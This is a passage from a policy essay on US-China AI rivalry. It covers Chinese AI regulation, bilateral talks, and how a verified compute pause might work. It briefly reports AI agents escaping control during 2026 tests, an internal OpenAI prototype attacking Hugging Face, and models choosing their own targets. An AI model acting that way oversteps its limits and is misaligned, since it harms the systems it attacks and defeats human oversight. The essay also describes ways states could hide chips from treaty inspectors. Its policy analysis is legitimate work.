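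*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Beijing clearly considers AI strategically important, but a government could take both steps if it saw AI as the next electricity.

American officials point to distillation as further evidence of a race. The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. Graylin finds it hard to believe that copying explains most Chinese progress, since researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers and American companies distil one another's models too. But a count of papers can't show whether a particular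 company copied, and Anthropic's records of Chinese firms harvesting its models' answers are more direct evidence. Still, distillation mainly shows that a company wants to stay close to the frontier cheaply. ByteDance's founder gave a clearer sign of wanting to win by rejecting distillation on the grounds that it would never put the company ahead.

Sheehan thinks Washington exaggerates Beijing's interest in AGI. But *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) also describes "an accelerating race" between the two countries to build the most powerful systems first. These views are compatible, because companies can compete to build ever more capable models even if China's leaders aren't pursuing AGI. Anyone who fears an unaligned AGI has as much reason to worry about that competition as about a state project.

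### What China requires of its own companies

China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Sheehan calls its rules the most extensive and detailed in the world. Developers must register their models and have them tested, under technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. Regulators have since added rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots, and are starting to deal with AI agents. In Sheehan's judgement, none of this dramatically slowed innovation. China's ability to keep up under these rules counts against the claim that any safety rules would give it the lead.

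China's early AI rules are weaker evidence about whether it guards against loss of control, because they were meant to protect the state's control over information. Testing whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers about politics won't show whether an agent would break into another company's servers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also cover only services offered to the public, and exempt models that a company keeps for its own use. OpenAI's prototype was an internal model when it attacked Hugging Face, so a Chinese equivalent would have fallen outside those rules.

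Chinese officials have nonetheless described loss of control as a risk. In September 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It lists risks including systems that copy themselves, acquire outside resources and try to seize control from people. Omohundro saw much the same danger in the chess robot. However, the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

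Other steps have focused more on building institutions. According to the essay in The Wire China, the State Council, China's cabinet, has been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, and a 2024 Party resolution proposed an AI security oversight system. In February 2025, leading Chinese experts launched an association, with government support, as China's counterpart to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The international network of those institutes left out Chinese institutions.

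President Xi Jinping has also called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and "always under human control", at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that Beijing set up. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" has often meant free of dependence on foreign suppliers, but "always under human control" is harder to read that way. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has pointed out that Chinese writers define loss of control in many ways.

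The Center for American Progress suggests a selfish reason for Xi to sincerely fear losing control of AI. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. But the think tank says the Party probably believes it has its own companies under control and expects the danger to come from an American company that rushes out a new model under pressure from competitors and investors. If that is right, Beijing could sincerely fear losing control of AI but see reason to slow only American companies.

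The Chinese government can stop companies when it wants to. According to Graylin, officials review AI models before public release, and companies need approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Beijing also blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents. But there is no well-known case in which regulators held back a Chinese model because it might escape human control, so it is hard to tell how seriously they enforce that part of their policy.

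### How Beijing received the calls to slow down

Two days after Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry to respond. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. Guo did not say whether China would consider slowing down.

State media were blunter. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Amodei and the officials who rejected a moratorium both wanted to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down. Ma said almost the same thing about the companies that Bessent says about China: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

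The accusation has some basis. In his essay, Amodei also urged tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, and he would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead allows. To Beijing, this plan means accepting that China stays behind. Amodei would not deny wanting that, but he also cited AI agents that had attacked real computer systems, and the experts quoted in *Global Times* hardly discussed those attacks.

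The state broadcaster CCTV was more constructive in a post around the start of September. The post set two conditions for talks, according to the Center for American Progress. The two governments would have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States would have to show that any rules also bound its own companies. The post also raised the possibility of jointly testing, and perhaps regulating, capabilities that could do serious harm.

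The Center for American Progress considers the condition about American companies mostly met, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. This is generous, because the federal government's arrangement for checking frontier models is secret. But that arrangement restricts American companies more than Chinese ones. It exempts Chinese open-weight models, while American officials kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks.

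### What the talks have produced

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open a channel on AI, and a year later they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start a dialogue on AI between the two governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent said the main aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, which is an aim both governments can share without slowing their own AI development.

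Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade setting is risky because China could offer more safety in exchange for looser chip controls. Sheehan warns against such a deal, because a government that takes precautions only as a concession is unlikely to carry them out well.

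Later that month Xi visited Washington and, according to the Chinese account summarised in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The name reflects Trump's preferred term for AI, which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). The name is therefore weak evidence that Beijing has adopted superintelligence as a goal.

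Bessent mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible topic for the US-China AI dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Guo welcomed the dialogue but repeated that China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance.

Progress after that was slow. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that the two sides had talked at a technical level but "we don't have anything to announce". Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said officials would use the trip to advance the dialogue, share good ways of testing advanced models and set up a direct line for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Three days before the meeting, Washington tightened its limits on Chinese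 access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

In Shenzhen, Xi again said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The main result on AI came the next day, when Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. He added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

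VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even if both sides keep to it, the agreement restricts how armies use AI, not how companies train it. It would not have prevented the escapes of 2026, which happened during tests and training. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

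### What would count as evidence of caution?

A cautious government would say that AI must stay under human control, but so would a government that wanted its rival to slow down while it caught up. Xi's statements are therefore weak evidence about which kind of government China has. An action that requires a sacrifice, such as delaying a leading Chinese model because of doubts about control, would be better evidence because the second kind of government would be much less likely to take it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks the two kinds equally likely, and that a cautious government would make such a statement 95 per cent of the time and the other kind 90 per cent of the time. Hearing the statement raises the probability of caution only from 50 to 51 per cent. If a cautious government would delay the model 30 per cent of the time and the other kind 3 per cent, seeing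 the delay would raise the probability to 91 per cent.

Several costly actions would be visible from outside China:

| What to watch | A cautious government | A government catching up | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests unreleased models for loss of control | Tests mainly what the public will see | Mandatory testing, first designed to control information |
| Open-weight models | Holds back a dangerous one despite the commercial loss | Lets companies keep releasing them | Major releases continued through the summer |
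| Incidents | Reports escapes by Chinese models | Keeps them quiet | An agreed channel, but no known Chinese report |
| Talks | Discusses methods in detail | Offers safety in return for chips | Technical talks, with few details published |

Open-weight models may be the hardest test of whether China fears losing control, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. They are also central to China's strategy for spreading its AI abroad. Some experts took Xi's speech at the World AI Cooperation Organization as a hint that Beijing might restrict them if security problems arose. Restricting them would hurt that strategy and would be hard to explain as propaganda.

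Chip purchases are more ambiguous evidence. Graylin argues that Beijing is slowing its own companies by making them seek approval for the H200, and Bessent confirms that there have been few Chinese orders. A government that expected AGI within a couple of years, and thought AGI would decide the balance of power, would presumably buy every chip it could. But Beijing is also trying to build its own chip industry, which would help it in a longer race. Its restraint suggests that it does not think AGI is imminent, but is little evidence of whether it fears AGI.

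Sheehan thinks talks between American and Chinese officials can provide evidence of whether the Chinese side takes a risk seriously. American officials can't rely on their counterparts' assurances alone, but in a detailed discussion they can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. Officials who had only prepared a speech would find this hard to fake, though it doesn't guarantee action.

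### Could an American sprint change China's choice?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling. Chinese leaders who now think of AI as a tool for economic growth might change their minds if the United States treated it as a way to dominate them. There is some evidence of this. After the Trump administration's AI Action Plan opened with a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Sheehan adds that leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume it has none.

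So far the effect seems limited. American companies have been racing for years, and a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project in 2024, but China has not visibly started one. This restraint may have little to do with trust in the United States. If China is holding back because its leaders doubt that AGI is near, a visible intelligence explosion could lead them to start racing, whatever Washington had said. They would have to make that decision with an American company already ahead.

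An American slowdown could influence China if Beijing could see it happening. It would disprove Ma's claim that companies never slow down, and give advocates of caution in China an example to cite. But Amodei wants to combine it with tighter chip controls, which many in Beijing would take as proof that the slowdown was aimed at China all along.

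## How could frontier compute be limited if China is not trusted?

Most people who campaign for a pause want China to stop too. PauseAI, the largest activist group, says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, wants enough major powers to agree to stop that none of them falls behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes both in a satirical dialogue, in which one speaker keeps proposing a treaty and the other keeps objecting that America can't stop alone. Lifland's plan comes closest to the unilateral pause the objector has in mind, because the United States would pause first, but its purpose is to get China to negotiate.

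Someone who accepts all this can still doubt that China would sign a treaty or keep to it. In that case, any limit on frontier compute has to work without trust. Inspectors could check that both countries comply. The United States could also slow down by no more than its lead allows, withhold chips until China accepts limits, or threaten to sabotage a Chinese project that goes too far.

### A pause that inspectors can check

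The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which Biden's order required a report. This would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about four times the permitted amount. Runs above 10²² would need approval. People could keep using existing models, but the halt on better ones might last for decades.

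Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, by a rough calculation, would need five years of continuous use to perform 10²⁴ operations. At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat parts of a declared training run to see whether the results matched. If they couldn't tell whether the chips were training a new model, they could have the power cut off.

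*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that new chips would be fairly easy to track. Besides the bottlenecks at TSMC and ASML, only three companies make the fast memory that the best AI chips need. A government could not secretly build a factory for such chips today. Existing chips would be harder to track. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

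How much a cheater could do with hidden chips depends on how many it could gather in one place without anyone noticing. The training times in this table assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its maximum:

| H100s at a hidden site | Power needed | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
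| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Has cooling equipment like a hotel's or hospital's | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually visible from space, unless someone hides it | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Hard to hide, but not impossible | 7 hours | 1 month |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated search of satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that if a government tried to hide a site, nobody could rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit in three days, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take it most of a year, which would give spies and whistleblowers more time to discover it.

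A determined government might also hide the electricity supply. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce more than the 130 megawatts that 100,000 H100s use. Chips' work per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for five years, the same computing power would need about 12 megawatts, close to the limit of what satellites reliably find. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could put a data centre on the seabed, though it is unclear whether one could be large enough to train a frontier model.

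### Better algorithms and the people who invent them

Even perfect control of chips would not hold AI at its present level, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A cheater who needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 each year, the lower of MIRI's more recent estimates, the cheater would need about 40. The draft treaty therefore bans research into better general AI as well as large training runs.

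Such a ban would be hard to police. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations in two leading models. No known method could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which are easier to detect.

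Inspectors could also watch the researchers. Scher thinks probably only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview them, station auditors in their companies, and offer asylum and money to whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

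These methods would work less well once AI systems did most of the research, because a government could copy the systems and run them without hiring anyone who might reveal the work. A treaty would therefore be easier to enforce if governments signed it before research became automated. By the autumn of 2026 AI was already speeding up that research, so governments may not have long to do this.

China and the United States would both have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, chip factories and AI companies. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether inspection is technically possible, not whether either government would allow it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the host may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. Such a right can be of little use if governments find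 it too provocative to exercise.

### How long would an agreement last?

Finding a violation helps only if there is time to respond. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that this time shrinks during a pause. Both countries stop training better models but keep installing chips, so with each month a cheater can reach the old frontier faster.

In Gan's main example, one country starts six months behind the other and compute doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later, it would need less than six. As this period shortens, the countries must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. After about 19 months, the period falls below about seven months, and the monitoring needed costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of them.

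If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months instead of 19, but if it cost twice as much, the countries would have no reason to sign. Shared commitments to safety research would extend the original 19 months to more than 25 by making cooperation more valuable. Gan chose the values in the example as illustrations, so these durations are not predictions. But the reasoning suggests that a treaty should also limit how many new chips the two countries install, because otherwise a long pause would gradually make cheating easier.

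This would be a serious problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. They would also declare their compute, allow inspections and make their research transparent. A five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's example would support, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or strict limits on new chips.

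Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would even begin. Under such a moratorium, the major powers would stop once tests showed that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as hacking. But armed forces want those abilities, so the test result meant to trigger the pause would also show generals that the model had become useful. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

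The objection is very strong against a moratorium that depends on good faith. It is weaker against a limit on training that governments set in advance and inspectors enforce, because governments would decide to stop before anyone had a useful weapon. But the military would still have a motive to cheat, and it is the part of a government best able to hide a data centre. That motive might weaken if generals thought the AI would choose its own targets, as several American models did in 2026.

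### Slowing down within the lead

A country that is far enough ahead of a rival it doesn't trust can slow down without the rival's cooperation. Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that governments might have to exempt these agreements from competition law. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

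The first two steps don't involve China, so the democracies could carry them out even if it refused to cooperate, but only until Chinese companies came too close to catching up. The plan therefore relies on the democracies' lead rather than trust, and the time it can gain is limited by how many months of that lead a slowdown would use up.

In late November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law to carry out the first two steps. It would require companies to assess risks, undergo outside tests and audits, and admit evaluators. Regulators could block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for work on safety. An expert agency could extend the wait.

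The outline does not limit compute. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers to stop companies from training or releasing models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. This addresses the danger more directly than a compute limit, because a better algorithm could produce a dangerous model within the limit. But judging a model's abilities and safety requires access to the model and tests that it can't fool, whereas an inspector can count chips from outside a company. Such a rule might work between Anthropic and an American regulator, but it would be harder to verify in China. Amodei would limit compute mainly for China, by restricting chip exports and remote access to data centres.

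Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. The first is a version of the China trap argument. A verified mutual pause would answer that reason but not the other two. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

David Sacks told worried companies to slow down by themselves, and Anthropic has already done some of this. It delayed the main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and it will not use a new frontier model to improve the abilities of later models for the first 14 days. Amodei answers that voluntary action isn't enough, because one company that didn't take part could endanger everyone. The proposed law would exempt smaller companies, which weakens Sacks's charge that regulation is meant to keep them out.

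Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) makes a similar complaint about established companies and adds that foreign governments could use an international agreement to restrict what American AI may say. It also notes that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company held back its GPT-2 model over fears of fake news that now look exaggerated. The GPT-2 episode is a reason to ask for evidence, but the 2026 warnings followed actual attacks on computers.

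Other critics think the plan is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported the response of Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence: "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the only sensible thing is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calls the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

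Häggström supposes, optimistically, that there would be six more generations of Anthropic's models between the start of full self-improvement and an extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks at most. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which might be enough time to learn something important about alignment but is longer than the American lead. The true delay would be shorter, because companies could continue their research with older models during each wait. Chinese companies would also have less to copy. Even so, if China didn't slow down too, the longer waits might use up much of the lead just when AI was improving fastest.

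*America First* asks whether the United States needs China's agreement at all, since no other country can produce a frontier model. That may be true for a while, which is a good argument for modest delays but not for a long unilateral pause.

The United States could publish AI safety research without trusting China or having a large lead over it. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on alignment and on keeping AI under control. It argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, because a Chinese company that used the research would be less likely to lose control of its models. Publishing would not slow AI development, and some safety methods also make models more useful. Still, it would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, which export controls and treaties might fail to prevent.

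### Chips as leverage

The United States has more power over China in compute than in any other part of AI development. Chhabra (2025), a former White House official who works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that China is investing heavily in energy, talent and compute but "meaningfully lags only on compute". Supporters of export controls hope this shortage will make Beijing more willing to accept limits, because if China can't win the race, an agreement that stops both sides may be its best option.

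Gan's model gives another reason to keep the follower short of chips. If a follower six months behind had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up through secret work in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Export controls could therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, even though China would see them as unfair. The controls could also make cheating easier to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licences that record where each chip goes, and software that lets a chip confirm its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. Governments could use the same records to stop smuggling now and to verify a treaty later.

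The United States could use its power over chips as pressure or as an incentive. Amodei would keep the controls in place while the two governments talked, so China would gain no access to chips by cooperating. Scher and colleagues would give countries that joined their coalition access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and deny chips to countries that stayed out. Their approach gives China a better reason to sign. Sheehan warned that a government might promise safety to get chips and then lose interest. The coalition plan avoids this problem because the chips would be in monitored sites, and inspectors could shut them down if the government broke its promise.

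Many critics think the controls make an agreement less likely. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes *Global Times* calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says a winner-takes-all view of AI in Washington raises the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

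The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, which could undermine verification. Inspectors can track new chips easily today because nearly all of the best ones pass through a few companies in countries friendly to the United States. They could track chips from Chinese factories only if the Chinese government let them in. The longer the controls last without producing an agreement, the more of China's compute may come from factories that the United States can neither cut off nor inspect.

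Unrestricted sales of the best American chips to China would give away the lead that makes a slowdown possible, with nothing in return. But that lead is useful as leverage only if Beijing knows what it would gain by agreeing to limits. Offering chips in monitored data centres, in return for limits that apply equally to Chinese and American companies, would test whether Beijing wants safety or only wants to catch up.

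### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a way to restrain both countries without a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state appeared close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. Since every state could expect this, none would try. They think this is already roughly the situation between the United States and China.

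A rival's sabotage would start with spying. Its agents or hackers could then secretly damage a model's training data or make the chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim might not notice the interference. If this failed, the rival could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A government could bury its data centre for protection, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would then take three to five times as long, which would give rivals more time to act.

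China would only have to believe that the United States could stop a dangerous project, without promising anything itself, and the United States would have to accept that China could do the same to it. If this worked, it would undermine the China trap argument, because a country that slowed down could still prevent its rival from finishing first. The threat of sabotage might also lead to inspections, because each state would have a reason to show its rivals that its ordinary AI services were harmless.

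Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, finds the threat hard to believe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Governments would also struggle to know when to attack, because AI improves gradually, with no obvious moment at which it becomes intolerable. If one side reached superintelligence undetected, it could probably block the attack. Mazarr fears that the two governments would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and start a war by mistake.

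Hendrycks and colleagues expect most sabotage to be done through computer attacks, so the number of targets for bombs matters less than Mazarr suggests. But such sabotage may only cause delay. Their model is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges but did not end its nuclear programme. A government with several data centres and copies of its models could recover, and it would be angrier and more secretive afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance which actions would provoke which response. That would reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but two governments able to agree on such a list might also be able to agree on limits.

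Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would improve its intelligence about the other and keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind. Above all, each would make itself harder to harm, by protecting its infrastructure against hackers, preparing for disasters and spreading out its AI facilities. This arrangement would resemble the nuclear balance more closely than MAIM does, because deterrence in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate.

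This is a good plan if AI advances in many small, uneven steps, as Mazarr expects, because no single breakthrough would let one country dominate the other and governments would have time to correct mistakes. But the plan does not limit frontier compute, and it could make a later limit harder to verify, because Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them from attack. Mazarr also grants that leaders might behave differently if they saw one sudden, decisive threshold ahead, so a promise not to attack would be least reliable in the intelligence explosion that worries Aschenbrenner.

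### What happened with biological weapons

Governments have given up a dangerous technology before without trusting their rivals. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered American stocks destroyed, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Officials had concluded that the weapons were of little military use because wind and sunlight made their effects unpredictable, victims took days to fall ill, and a disease could spread back to the attacker's own troops. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

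The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected this but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

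Advocates of racing can find considerable support in this history. The Soviet Union signed a treaty, cheated on an enormous scale and escaped exposure for about 17 years, while in Gan's example a country would have only months to respond to cheating. American restraint did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop either. Ken Alibek, a leading figure in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were still secretly making biological weapons. If Beijing were equally suspicious, a slowdown by American companies might not influence it unless Chinese inspectors could confirm the slowdown themselves.

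But the history also shows that a great power can stop alone and be no worse off. The Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from its cheating, and its program killed at least 66 of its own people in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. Nixon's decision also counts against the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that armed forces will always want the abilities a moratorium would forbid. Armed forces can lose interest in a weapon that they cannot reliably aim or control, and critics of racing say an unaligned AGI would be such a weapon.

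The comparison is weakest on what a country loses by stopping. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his advisers did not much want, and he had a better deterrent. AI has enormous civilian value, and many generals think it will win wars. If AGI could be controlled and gave its owner a decisive advantage, secret cheating would be far more dangerous than it was in the Soviet case. A government would have to be convinced that it could not control AGI before it would give it up as readily as Nixon gave up biological weapons.

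A data centre with 100,000 chips is also much harder to hide from inspectors than a Soviet weapons laboratory, which could be disguised as a vaccine factory because both used much the same equipment. However, eight chips in an office are easier to hide than a vaccine factory.
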